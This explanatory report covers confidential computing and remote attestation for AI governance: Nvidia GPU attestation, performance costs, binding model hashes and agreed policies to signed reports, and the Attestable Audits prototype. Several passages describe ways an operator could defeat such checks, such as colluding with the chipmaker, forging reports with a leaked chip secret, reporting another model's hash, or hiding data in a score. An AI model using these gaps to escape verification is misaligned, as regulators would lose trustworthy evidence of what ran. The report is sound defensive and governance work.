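# Demonstrations of AI governance using GPU confidential computing and remote attestation

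## What are confidential computing and remote attestation?

Confidential computing uses a machine's hardware to keep its operator from reading or altering the code and data of software running on it. An accompanying procedure, remote attestation, lets a distant party check signed evidence of what the machine is running before sending it secrets or relying on its results. *They don't care about this* (Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues, 2026) notes that the messaging service Signal, privacy-preserving databases and blockchain systems use the technology. Since 2023, a few groups have also tried it for AI governance, to show outsiders which AI model ran, on which chip and under which agreed rules.

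Confidential computing is meant to protect data while a processor is working on it. Ordinary encryption protects data on a disk or crossing a network, but a processor normally has to decrypt data to work on it, and anyone who controls the machine's operating system can then read it. The reference definition comes from the industry's association, the Confidential Computing Consortium, in *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022). It covers protection of data "in use", but only if that protection is based on hardware and an outsider can check it by attestation.

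### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called its hash. The same file always gives the same hash, while changing a single bit gives a completely different one. With a secure modern function such as SHA-384, nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share a hash, so comparing hashes is as good as comparing the files. A developer can also publish the hash of a large secret file, such as the weights of an AI model (the numbers that training produces), without revealing the file.

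A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The holder of the private key signs a message with it, and anyone with the matching public key can check that this holder signed exactly this message. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular person or device. Certificates can form chains. The chipmaker AMD, for example, uses one top key to certify a key for each processor family, then uses the family key to certify a key unique to each chip. Anyone who trusts the top key can follow the chain down to a single processor in a data centre.

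### Enclaves

An enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is the protected area. The Confidential Computing Consortium defines it as providing some assurance that unauthorised parties cannot view or change the data inside, or change the code that processes it. Intel's older SGX technology protects a single program. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. Cloud companies run many virtual machines on one physical server. A virtual machine protected like this is called a confidential virtual machine.

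On a normal server, the hypervisor, the program that manages the virtual machines, can read all of their memory. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes how AMD prevents this. A small separate processor on the chip creates a new encryption key for each confidential virtual machine. Circuits in the memory controller use the key to encrypt everything the machine writes to memory, and the hypervisor never has access to the key. Other hardware checks detect whether the hypervisor has swapped memory pages or restored old contents. The hypervisor can still switch the virtual machine off. It can also observe when and for how long the machine does certain things, which sometimes reveals information about the data.

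The root of trust is the secret key and first code built into the chip, and every later check depends on it. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip during production, and the chip derives its private signing key from them. The manufacturer issues a certificate for the matching public key.

### Measurement

A measurement is a hash of a piece of firmware, software or data, taken as the machine loads it. A running system has many layers, and each layer usually measures the next one before handing over control. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out the internet engineering community's common vocabulary for attestation. In its example, code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, the small program that starts the operating system, and the bootloader then measures the operating system's kernel.

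Rather than keep a long list of hashes, the hardware can fold each new one into a running value:

new value = H(old value, H(component))

Here H is the hash function. For a machine that loads firmware, then a kernel, then an application, the calculation runs:

m₁ = H(0, H(firmware))
m₂ = H(m₁, H(kernel))
m₃ = H(m₂, H(application))

If someone alters one byte of the firmware, H(firmware) changes, which changes m₁ and therefore m₂ and m₃. Loading the same components in a different order also changes the result. The altered firmware can't restore the expected m₃ later, because the hardware has no command for setting the value directly. It only allows more data to be hashed into the current value, and finding data that would produce the expected m₃ would require breaking the hash function. *Trusted Platform Module (TPM)* (Haab, 2025) gives the same rule for the separate security chips found in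 many computers. AMD's secure processor measures the initial memory page by page. For each page, it creates a record containing the old value, the hash of the page's contents, and the page's address, type and access permissions. The SHA-384 hash of that record becomes the new value.

The chain covers only the components that someone chose to measure. AMD's launch measurement typically covers the firmware, the kernel, the small initial file system and the start-up settings. It leaves out anything the machine loads after boot, including files on disk and code from the network. Intel's TDX has additional registers for measuring what loads later. According to *SoK* (2025), a review of confidential virtual machines in public clouds, one TDX register holds the measurement from before launch, and software inside the virtual machine can extend four others while it runs. This matters for AI because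 model weights are the sort of large file that a machine loads after boot.

### One attestation, from request to decision

In *Security for AI with Confidential Computing*, Bursell (2025), who directs the Confidential Computing Consortium, uses an example to explain why attestation is needed. He does not trust a man in the audience with a program, so he asks him to run it inside an enclave. The man says he has done so. Bursell cannot rely on that answer because it comes from the person he does not trust, so the evidence has to come from the hardware.

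Birkholz and colleagues name the roles in remote attestation. The attester is the machine being examined. The verifier checks the attester's evidence on behalf of the relying party, which uses the result to make a decision. The chip's manufacturer usually acts as the endorser, vouching for the chip's signing key. The reference value provider publishes the measurements that a genuine, approved configuration should produce. One party may fill several of these roles.

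1. The verifier picks a nonce, a random number it has never used before, and sends it to the machine.
2. Software inside the enclave creates a new pair of keys for a secure connection. It passes the nonce and a hash of the new public key to the chip's security hardware.
3. The hardware writes an attestation report containing the measurements, the firmware versions, certain security settings and the material from step 2, and signs the whole with the chip's private key.
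4. The machine returns the report together with the chip's certificate.
5. The verifier follows the certificate up to the manufacturer's top key and checks the signature. It looks for its own nonce in the report, rejects firmware versions with known flaws, and compares the measurements with the reference values.
6. The relying party acts on the outcome. It may send its data, accept a result or refuse to go on. In a common arrangement, key release, it hands over the decryption key for a file such as a set of model weights only if every check passes.

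The nonce prevents replay, in which an operator saves a good report on Monday, loads different software on Tuesday and sends Monday's report again. Because the report includes the nonce, the verifier knows that the chip signed it after the nonce was created. Birkholz and colleagues note that the machine's state may still change just after the signature, and that the measurements in a fresh report may date from a much earlier boot. The public key in step 2 prevents an operator from forwarding a genuine report from a trustworthy machine while the conversation runs with an untrustworthy one. Only the enclave that produced the report holds the matching private key, so a connection that uses the key must end inside that enclave.

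The verifier may be software that the relying party runs itself or an attestation service run by another company. Using a service is simpler, but the relying party then also has to trust the company that runs it.

### Reference values and reproducible builds

A matching measurement shows that the machine loaded a particular set of files, but not that those files are trustworthy. Asad and colleagues describe this as "identity, not behavior". If a program contains a backdoor, the chip will still measure the program correctly and sign the result. Someone has to read the source code and verify that the hash in the report corresponds to it.

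A reproducible build connects a hash to source code, because anyone can rebuild the source into a bit-for-bit identical file with the same hash. Most software is not reproducible by default. Compilers insert the date or the name of a folder, and file systems list their contents in varying order, so two honest builds of the same source differ slightly and have completely different hashes. When builds are reproducible, most users don't need to rebuild the software themselves, because one independent rebuilder who publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substitution.

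In practice this link is often missing. Wilde and colleagues examined 115 enclave deployments and found that 91% could not be reproduced. Of the 115, 88 lacked public source code, a public reference value to compare it with, or both. The team matched the measurement for ten of the other 27, three of them only after the developers supplied information that was not public. Ten of the twelve developers they interviewed said reproducibility was not a priority or that they had not considered it. Most of the sample came from a public list of projects for Intel's older SGX, but the researchers found the same problem on TDX and SEV-SNP. When a deployment cannot be reproduced, an outsider can check that the software has not changed but has to take the developer's word for what it does.

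Even careful projects rely on closed-source code at the lowest layers, because chipmakers do not publish the source of their processors' microcode and security firmware. Outsiders therefore cannot rebuild it. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) accept this because the same vendor already signs the attestation. They add that the firmware is identical for every customer, so an operator cannot target one victim with a modified version.

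### Two promises and the assumption beneath them

Trask and colleagues describe an enclave as offering two properties, privacy and veracity. Privacy means the operator cannot see the data, and veracity means the operator cannot run a different program and pass off its output as the result the user asked for. Both depend on the software inside the enclave as well as on the chip. For example, if the enclave accepts remote logins, an administrator could change the code after the chip has signed a measurement of it.

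Both promises depend on the operator and the hardware maker not colluding. The operator runs the machine but lacks the keys that certify chips, which the manufacturer holds. Together, they could certify a key that belongs to no real enclave and use it to sign a flawless report about software that never ran, and no check in the six steps above would detect this. The user therefore no longer has to trust a long list of cloud staff and software suppliers, but must place a great deal of trust in one chipmaker's factories, firmware and custody of the top keys.

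A leaked secret would break the assumption just as collusion would. Asad and colleagues recount that researchers chained several firmware flaws to extract the root secret from first-generation SEV-SNP chips, which was enough to forge attestation reports for the affected chips.

### From cloud customers to AI governance

Rules about AI increasingly refer to facts that outsiders cannot see. The EU's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, observes that regulators in the EU, the US and the UK have relied on developers' own figures for such quantities, with no independent technical means of checking them. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, notes in *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI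 deployment* (2023) that a developer may also test one model for safety and deploy another, and users have no technical way to tell.

Developers resist opening their weights and training data to inspectors because these are their most valuable secrets. Attestation could let a developer prove a single fact about a workload while keeping the rest secret. Ansari's examples are that a particular safety evaluation ran and gave a particular result, that a forbidden dataset was not used in training, and that total training compute stayed under a limit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) applies the idea to treaties, with chips that would sign certificates of how a state produced a model or an output. These are proposals, and Ansari classes governance-grade attestation on AI chips as still needing research and development.

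The difficulty is that chipmakers designed the technology for a different conflict. In commercial use, a customer such as a hospital with patient records distrusts a cloud company. The customer fears a dishonest administrator or a hacker who has taken over the hypervisor, and the company itself wants the protection to work because it is selling it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes the cloud products as in effect joint ventures between hardware vendors and cloud operators, and stresses that enclaves defend against software attacks, so users have to judge the physical surroundings separately. The customer therefore relies on the cloud company to keep people with probes away from the chips in its building, even though it doesn't trust the same company to run the hypervisor.

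That split does not exist in the governance case. An inspecting party (a regulator, a treaty body or a rival state) distrusts the chip owner, who holds and operates the hardware. The chip owner also chose the software and may gain a great deal from a false report. It may have a laboratory and months in which to attack the hardware physically. The Confidential Computing Consortium's goal is for attacks not to be "economically or logically viable", but it concedes that nation states may weigh the costs differently. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that it is unclear how robust current chips are against adversaries, and that new ones may be necessary. Ansari judges that there is a substantial but narrowing gap between commercial attestation and a version that could resist a state that holds the chips.

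The priority also shifts from privacy, which a hospital cares about first, to veracity, which matters most to an inspecting party. This is because a chip owner running its own model on its own data doesn't need to keep either private from itself. Privacy from the operator matters again when the inspecting party supplies its own secrets, such as unpublished test questions.

A proof of this kind is useful only if the inspecting party can attest the model, the chip and the policy. Attesting the model means establishing which weights and code ran. Attesting the chip means establishing that the report came from genuine hardware in a known state. The policy is the set of rules the two sides agreed on, such as who has to approve the code before it runs and which results may leave the enclave.

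## How does an Nvidia GPU prove which chip it is and what state it is in?

Most AI computation happens on graphics processing units (GPUs), separate chips with their own memory. A confidential virtual machine on the CPU does not protect them, and the CPU's hardware blocks a GPU from reading the virtual machine's private memory. Nvidia addressed this with the H100, a data-centre GPU of its Hopper generation and the first GPU with a confidential computing mode. Nvidia introduced the mode in a 2023 post, *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPUs for Secure and Trustworthy AI*, but has published few technical details. Much of what outsiders know about how the mode works comes from *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), first released as *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*. The researchers, from IBM and Ohio State University, intercepted the communication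 between Nvidia's software and an H100 and compared it with Nvidia's patents.

### The key in the chip

Nvidia burns a unique private key into each H100 using fuses, which are switches in the silicon that can be set only once. This key is the chip's root of trust. Because it is unique, Nvidia's certificate for the matching public key identifies a single chip. According to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* (2026), software, firmware and the host (the server's operating system and hypervisor, which the operator controls) never have access to the private key.

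The GPU signs attestation reports with an attestation key, part of a key pair it derives from measurements of its start-up state each time it starts. It uses the fused key to sign the new public key. Gu and colleagues traced a chain of five certificates: one for the attestation key, one for the device, and three above them for Nvidia's provisioning authority, the GPU model and Nvidia's root. The GPU supplies the first two. The other three come from the driver, the software the operating system uses to control the GPU. A compromised driver could supply a false root certificate, so the verifier replaces the driver's copy with its own.

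### Secure boot and confidential mode

Several small processors inside the GPU manage its security and resources, and they start one after another. In secure boot, each stage runs the next one only if its firmware carries a valid signature from Nvidia. In measured boot, the chip also records a hash of the firmware it loaded. The hashes show which signed version is running, so they can reveal an old version that has a known flaw but still carries a valid signature.

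On the H100, the Foundation Security Processor starts first. It checks the firmware of the GPU System Processor, which controls the rest of the chip and starts a dedicated security processor called SEC2. The driver includes the GPU System Processor's firmware as a file and supplies it during start-up, so Nvidia can update this firmware along with the driver.

The host decides whether the GPU runs in confidential mode. In a governance case, the host belongs to the chip owner, so an inspector needs signed evidence of the mode. To turn on confidential mode, the host sends a request and resets the GPU. The GPU's firmware then wipes the memory and sets up a hardware firewall before opening the PCIe link, the standard connection between a CPU and its add-on devices. A third setting follows the same steps but leaves the protections off so that developers can find out why their software runs slowly.

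Confidential mode also disables the GPU's performance counters, because an attacker could use them to infer something about the data. This suits a cloud customer, but it also prevents an inspecting party from using the counters to estimate how much computation a job required.

Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by acting as a hostile host. The H100 exposes its control registers, small storage cells that set and show its status, through a 16-megabyte window. Their program read the whole window in four-byte steps, about 4.2 million reads, on one GPU in normal mode and another in confidential mode. In normal mode, 7.94% of the reads returned a non-zero value. In confidential mode, 99.78% returned zero, and only 1,042 positions (0.02%) returned a value. The firewall also blocks the host from the protected region, which makes up most of the GPU's memory.

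### The encrypted link to the CPU

The driver runs inside the confidential virtual machine and opens a session with the GPU before sending it any work. The session uses the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard that lets a computer and an attached device authenticate and agree on keys. The two sides negotiate one master secret and derive every other key from it. Gu and colleagues listed 44 derived keys on the H100. Of these, 32 protect bulk data. Each of the eight copy engines has four of them, because each direction of transfer uses one key for ordinary programs and another for the operating system's kernel.

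The GPU still cannot read the virtual machine's private memory, so the data takes a detour. To load a set of model weights, for example:

1. The driver encrypts the weights inside the virtual machine's private memory.
2. It copies the encrypted data to a bounce buffer, an area of ordinary memory that both the GPU and the host can read.
3. A copy engine on the GPU fetches the data, checks it for tampering and decrypts it into the protected region of GPU memory.

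Results travel back the same way. A counter that advances with every message prevents the host from replaying an old one.

Once the data arrives, the GPU computes on it in decrypted form. The H100 doesn't encrypt its memory, but Nvidia considers the memory secure against "everyday physical attack tools" because the memory chips sit in the same package as the processor.

### The signed report and its verification

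The procedure follows the general pattern of remote attestation, with some steps particular to Nvidia:

1. The verifier collects the five certificates and checks each signature up to the root. It asks Nvidia's revocation service whether the company has withdrawn any of them.
2. It sends the GPU a nonce and checks the signed report that comes back, which holds 64 measurement records and a block of data identifying the driver and firmware versions.
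3. It downloads Nvidia's reference values for exactly those versions and compares the measurements with them. Nvidia publishes the values in signed files called Reference Integrity Manifests, and the verifier checks those signatures too.
4. If everything matches, the user can set the GPU to "ready", and programs can start using it.

Most users leave verification to the Nvidia Remote Attestation Service, which returns a signed result. They can also run a verifier themselves. Nvidia suggests this for machines without an internet connection, but warns that local revocation data may be out of date. A local verifier still depends on Nvidia. According to the documentation for Intel's Trust Authority attestation service (Intel, 2026), its local option obtains the reference values and revocation status from Nvidia.

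Attestation takes little time. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *ENCLAVEX*, measured an average of 1.16 seconds over 100 combined attestations of a TDX virtual machine and an H200, a Hopper GPU with more memory than the H100. They ran an open-source verifier on the same server, which removed network delays. It did not recognise all of the H200's measurements, so they skipped the unknown ones. They also had to skip one check of the CPU's evidence because their Intel system was a pre-production model. An inspecting party would therefore need to know which checks a verifier had made, as well as the result.

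### What the report contains and what it lacks

Intel publishes a sample result for Blackwell, Nvidia's generation after Hopper. Its contents fall into three groups:

- Device identity: the hardware model, a unique device number, and the validity and revocation status of the certificates.
- Firmware: the versions of the driver and of the GPU's start-up firmware, and whether the measurements match Nvidia's reference values for both.
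- Configuration: whether secure boot is on and whether debugging is off.

The result also records whether the nonce matched.

The GPU's report contains no information about the workload: no hash of the model weights, no prompts or outputs, and no training code. Intel's sample also doesn't include the chip's location or a count of the operations it has performed. The weights reach the GPU later, as ordinary encrypted data, and Nvidia describes attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up. A GPU would therefore produce the same report whether it went on to run a dangerous model or a harmless one. Evidence about the model has to come from software in the virtual machine, which can hash the weights before loading them.

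### Why the CPU needs attesting too

Intel states that a GPU on its own "is not a complete TEE" (trusted execution environment). The virtual machine on the CPU holds the weights and prompts before they go to the GPU, holds the encryption keys for the link, and chooses which programs the GPU runs. If an operator connected a genuine H100 in confidential mode to an ordinary virtual machine, the GPU's report would pass every check, but the operator could read the data before encryption or substitute a different program.

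A combined attestation covers both the CPU and the GPU. With Intel TDX and Intel's attestation service, software in the virtual machine collects a signed report from each chip and sends the two together. Intel's service checks the CPU's report and forwards the GPU's report to Nvidia's service. Intel's service then verifies the signature on Nvidia's response and includes it in its own signed result, so the relying party receives one document with a section for each chip. If Nvidia's service is unavailable, Intel's service issues no result.

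With AMD SEV-SNP, the verifier checks AMD's signed report and certificates instead of Intel's. Nvidia says its attestation service checks the GPU's report together with measurements from an Intel or AMD CPU.

Two valid signatures alone do not show that the two chips were working together, because an operator might present a CPU report from one server and a GPU report from another. The driver links the two chips by opening the encrypted session with a particular GPU and requesting that GPU's report. The CPU's measurements therefore need to cover the driver and the program that checks the GPU. If a virtual machine installs them after boot and nothing measures them, the evidence does not link the two chips.

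### What Blackwell changed for a single chip

Nvidia supports confidential mode on three Blackwell products: the RTX PRO 6000, the HGX B200 and the HGX B300. The main advance, encrypted links between GPUs, matters only for machines with several GPUs. For a single GPU, the procedure is largely the same as on the H100. Intel's sample result for Blackwell includes the certificate, nonce, firmware and driver checks that Gu and colleagues found on the H100.

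Gu and colleagues expected Blackwell to remove the bounce buffer. Under a design known as trusted I/O, the GPU reads the virtual machine's private memory directly while hardware encrypts the PCIe link. The CPU must also support this design, which Intel calls TDX Connect and AMD calls SEV-TIO. By mid-2026, the bounce buffer was still in use. Schambach and colleagues noted that Nvidia did not yet support either technology, and Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that copies to and from a B200 still went through bounce buffers.

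It is less clear whether Blackwell encrypts the GPU's own memory. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Confidential LLM Inference* that Blackwell fixes this weakness of the H100, but they tested only an H100. Asad and Grunseid also describe the memory as encrypted, but they measured speed and took the security as given. Nvidia's 2026 post mentions encrypting traffic between GPUs but not encrypting their memory. An inspecting party worried about physical attacks would need a direct answer from Nvidia or a test of the chip.

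### How much slower confidential mode is

Confidential computing hardly slows the GPU's arithmetic. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) measured matrix multiplication on a B300 at 0.998 times its normal speed. The slowdown occurs in communication between the CPU and the GPU.

Encrypting the link to the GPU slows copying. In 2023 Nvidia measured about 4 gigabytes per second over the encrypted link, limited by how fast the CPU could encrypt. At that rate, filling the H100's 80 gigabytes of memory takes 20 seconds. On a B200, Asad and Grunseid recorded between 3.5 and 10 gigabytes per second in different tests, compared with 51.6 in normal mode. The delay rarely matters for a system that loads its weights once, but it recurs each time a system swaps models.

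The other cost comes with every command. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the CPU may send the GPU nearly two hundred commands for each step. Asad and Grunseid, who work for the confidential computing vendor Confidential.ai, ran the same jobs on one server with the mode on and off. Sending a command took 3.45 microseconds in normal mode and 15.7 in confidential mode, which gives a simple rule:

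added time per step ≈ number of commands × 12 microseconds

In a test of a nine-billion-parameter model served with vLLM, a popular program for running language models, each step needed about 185 commands. The rule predicts 2.2 milliseconds of delay per step, and the measured step time rose by 2.28 milliseconds, from 4.51 to 6.79. Throughput fell by a third. Software can avoid most of this delay by recording a sequence of commands and sending them together as a CUDA graph. In a synthetic test with 181 commands per step, this cut the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times. Larger batches also help, because more requests share the same delay.

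Published results vary widely for these reasons. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) used the same type of Google Cloud machine as Trask and colleagues' double-blind evaluation of a Gemini model. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) tested a harder case, in which one H100 repeatedly swaps models in and out of memory. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) is an early comparison of the H100 and H200. Several of these researchers work for companies that sell confidential computing, but none works for Nvidia.

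| GPU | Workload | Throughput lost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Llama 2 | 4–8% | Chrapek and colleagues |
| H100, H200 | Three language models | Under 9% on average, near zero for a 70-billion-parameter model on the H100 | *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* |
| H100 | Mistral 7B and Qwen3 30B at a fixed request rate | 15% and 17.5% | Wang and colleagues |
| H100 | Repeated model swapping | 31–41% | Martínez Ibarra and colleagues |
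| H200 | Llama 3.1 8B, batches of 1 to 64 | 35–63%, lower for larger batches | Schambach and colleagues |
| B200 | Qwen3 8B, unmodified serving software | 34–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| B200 | Qwen2.5 72B, patched serving software | About 1% in most tests, 6.5% at worst | Asad and Grunseid |
| B300, RTX PRO 6000 | Language model serving | 13–27% | Yin and Wang |

The studies do not all calculate losses the same way. Wang and colleagues published gaps of 17.7% and 21.1%, calculated as a share of the slower, confidential throughput. In the table, those gaps and the model-swapping result are shares of normal throughput instead. The H200 percentages are the overheads as published. Wang and colleagues also found that users wait longer for a reply to begin, with the time to the first token rising by 21.8% for the smaller model and 27.8% for the larger one.

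Trask and colleagues say the compute overhead of their evaluation system is less than 5% and cite Nvidia's 2023 post, but that post contains no such percentage. Nvidia wrote only that performance is close to normal when the amount of computation is large compared with the amount of input data. In a newer post, Nvidia reports throughput losses of 1.0% to 7.5% for a 397-billion-parameter model on a B300 server. Nvidia advertises "up to 98%" of normal performance there. Two of the fourteen throughput results reach that level, and four show losses of more than 5%.

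Large models, large batches or carefully tuned software can therefore keep the loss below 5%, but that is not a safe assumption. Wang and colleagues, whose test hardware most closely matches the Gemini pilot's, measured a loss three times as large, although with different models and software. Even a 20% slowdown would matter little for a safety evaluation that runs once, but it would matter more if a regulator wanted a company to run its whole service in confidential mode. Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15–25% extra capacity as a starting point for similar single-H100 systems.

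### What outsiders could not establish

Nvidia has released the source code of its kernel driver and some of its attestation tools, but the GPU's firmware and much of the remaining software are closed. Gu and colleagues modified the open driver to log its messages and intercepted calls to the encryption library. This let them confirm the keys in use, the certificate chain, the report format and the effect of the firewall.

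They also found that the link is not fully encrypted. The driver encrypts the contents of management messages but not their headers, so a host that finds the message queue in memory can see how long a message is and sometimes infer the type of command. Some commands to SEC2 travel unencrypted but with an authentication code, so the host can read them but cannot alter them undetected. The team reported its findings to Nvidia.

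Other parts of the design remained out of reach:

- They could not determine what the 1,042 readable register positions do, and called on Nvidia to explain them.
- They could not settle which processor produces the attestation report. An Nvidia talk assigned the task to the Foundation Security Processor, while the company's patents assign it to SEC2.
- They found no public description of how SEC2 receives and updates its firmware, and could only suppose that the GPU checks a signature first.
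- They could not observe how Nvidia's closed CUDA driver launches a program on the GPU, so their account of how it protects this step is partly conjecture.

The first of these gaps concerns what a host might learn or change, and the next two concern the parts of the chip that produce the evidence. Because that firmware is closed, a matching measurement shows only that the GPU runs what Nvidia released. The study also did not attempt sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package to probe its memory, which it describes as difficult and likely to destroy the chip.

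## How can an attestation identify the model and the policy?

Software in the confidential virtual machine can supply the evidence about the model that the GPU's report lacks. It hashes the weights as it loads them and puts the hash in the field of the CPU's attestation report that also holds the nonce and the hash of the session key. The chip signs whatever the software puts in that field.

### From the weights to a signed report

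*Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) describes how to check which model is running when a developer publishes the server software but keeps the weights secret. The chip does not check the hash of the weights, so a server could load one model and report the hash of another, and the chip's signature would still be valid. The inspecting party therefore first checks the server's measurement against the public source. It can then trust the reported hash because it has read the code that calculated it.

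The server also has to hash the copy it uses. If it hashed the file on disk and then read it again, the chip owner could swap the file in between.

*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter approach, tested with an H100. Its system, CORDE, keeps a list of approved weight hashes inside the virtual machine's image and checks the model against it before loading. The launch measurement therefore covers the choice of model. However, approving a new model requires building a new image and publishing a new reference value.

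Hashing a large model takes longer than attesting the chips. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) measured both on an Intel TDX machine with one H100. Hashing accounted for nearly all of the 27 seconds the system spent on measurements for Llama-3.1-8B, a 15-gigabyte model, while the CPU and GPU attestations took 0.75 seconds. These steps raised the total time for a single prompt from 14.5 to 43.3 seconds. For a session of 50 prompts, the total rose only from 227 to 256 seconds, because the system hashed the model once. At the same speed, hashing a terabyte of weights would take about half an hour, unless the software hashed parts of the file in parallel.

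### From the report to an answer

The session key ties a user's connection to the attested enclave, so answers on that connection come from the software that loaded the model.

The user cannot pass this assurance on, because both ends of an encrypted session hold the same keys and the user could have invented the transcript. A regulator who was not part of the conversation needs a signed statement about the answer itself. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses a series of signed statements. The first contains the hash of the weights, which the system calculates once at start-up. The next fixes the private inputs before the computation begins. The last links the model, the inputs and the system prompt to the output. The system prompt is a standing instruction that the operator places before the user's text, and changing it can make the same weights behave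 very differently.

### Key release

In key release, the weights stay encrypted until a machine passes attestation. Nvidia's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* divides the work as follows:

1. The model provider builds and signs the virtual machine's image and encrypts the weights. It places the decryption key in a key management service, along with the conditions for releasing it.
2. The platform operator sets up the firmware and the GPU's confidential mode, then starts the provider's image.
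3. The verifier checks the CPU, the GPU and the machine's software by attestation. Disabled security features and unapproved GPU settings are also grounds for refusal.
4. If everything passes, a key broker sends the key into the virtual machine over a secure channel. The machine decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts answering requests.

The broker must also know which program inside the machine is requesting a key. *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*, from the vendor Confidential AI, describes confidential virtual machines that run many containers, which are packaged programs that start after the machine launches. All containers on one machine share a launch measurement, so any of them could have requested another's key. The company therefore gave each workload its own identity. The same program now receives no key if it is started with different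 settings.

Key release restricts only those who never had a readable copy of the weights, such as a customer or a cloud company. An inspecting party can use it to control where a model goes after the developer hands it over, but the developer who trained the model still has the original and can run it on any other machine.

### Policy as approved code

To make a policy checkable, the two sides write its rules as code and settings and approve them before the run. The attestation can then include a hash of the code and settings, so either side can check that the approved version ran.

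Imamura describes how this works with confidential containers. When the host starts the virtual machine, it puts the hash of a policy file, which lists the hashes of the containers allowed to run, into a dedicated field of the CPU's report. A program inside the machine, the policy engine, hashes the file it receives, compares the result with the field, and then starts only the listed containers. The inspecting party checks the measurement of the policy engine, the hash of the policy file, and the container hashes listed in it.

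A policy can cover several kinds of rule:

- An evaluation script sets the questions, the model's settings and the scoring. In the 2026 double-blind evaluation of a Gemini model, for example, both sides had to approve the code before it ran.
- An output rule controls what may leave the enclave. In CORDE, a user's data can leave only after the software has recorded its exact contents, its recipient and the reason in a log that the user can inspect. On a benchmark of agents that often call outside services, this recording added 0.44% to the time per task.
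- A usage limit controls what the model may do. Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026), in *KNOX*, built a test environment for regulators on Intel TDX and an H100. For each prompt, the system writes a list of the applicable regulations, the expected sequence of tool calls, the permitted system calls and any stopping conditions. A monitor compares each of the agent's actions with the list and blocks any that do not match.

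Some of KNOX's rules are not fixed in code. To check whether an action complies with a privacy law, the monitor queries another language model. Both sides can approve that model and its instructions by hash, but they cannot know in advance what it will output in each case.

### A worked case: Attestable Audits

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, combined these links in a prototype at the University of Cambridge. A developer wants to keep a model's weights secret, an auditor wants to keep the test secret, and users want to know that the model answering them is the one that passed.

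The prototype ran on AWS Nitro Enclaves, which are isolated virtual machines on Amazon's servers. The enclave had no GPU, so the model ran on four CPU cores. The team used an Nvidia L40S GPU only for an unprotected comparison. Amazon's hypervisor isolates the enclaves, so everyone involved has to trust Amazon, which runs the servers and signs the attestations.

In a preparation stage, the developer can shrink the model by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model needs less memory. An enclave receives the encrypted original, quantizes it, hashes both versions and publishes an attestation linking the two hashes. It then encrypts the smaller model and returns it to the developer.

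The audit itself has five steps:

1. A new enclave starts from a public image, creates a pair of keys, and publishes an attestation covering the image and the public key.
2. The developer and the auditor each check this attestation. The developer encrypts the model so that only this enclave can read it, and the auditor does the same with the audit code and test data.
3. The enclave decrypts everything and runs the audit code on the model in a sandbox, a closed-off area where the code can't interfere with the rest of the enclave.
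4. The audit code outputs one overall result, such as a score.
5. The enclave hashes the model and the audit materials and signs an attestation linking them to the result. It publishes the result and the attestation in a transparency log, then shuts down.

When someone wants to use the model, another enclave downloads the audit's attestation and includes it in its own attestation. The developer loads the model again, and the enclave hashes it and shuts down if the hash differs from the audited model's. The user checks the enclave's attestation and sends an encrypted prompt. The answer comes with an attestation linking it to the prompt, the model's hash and the audit result. If the answer reveals a fault that the audit missed, the user can show this attestation to a regulator.

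The paper's text describes an audit-stage attestation that covers the result, but the published pseudocode signs only the hashes of the model and the audit materials and publishes the result separately. Someone who followed the pseudocode could publish a different score next to a genuine attestation. The paper also omits replay protection, which it notes a real system would need.

The auditor and the regulator agree on the audit code, which the developer does not see. The developer therefore relies on the sandbox, and on the code being limited to one overall result, to stop the code from leaking the weights. The strength of that limit depends on the result's format, since a score with many decimal places could carry a little hidden data.

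### What the prototype measured

The team ran a 4-bit quantized version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with eight billion weights, and used the 16-bit version for the GPU comparison. They tested each configuration on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test; XSum, a news summarisation test; and ToxicChat, a set of user messages that includes attempts to provoke harmful answers.

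| | Enclave, 4 CPU cores | No enclave, 4 CPU cores | No enclave, 8 CPU cores | No enclave, L40S GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Time for 100,000 tokens | 15 hours | 14 hours | 8 hours | 8 minutes |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| XSum similarity to reference summary | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
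| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

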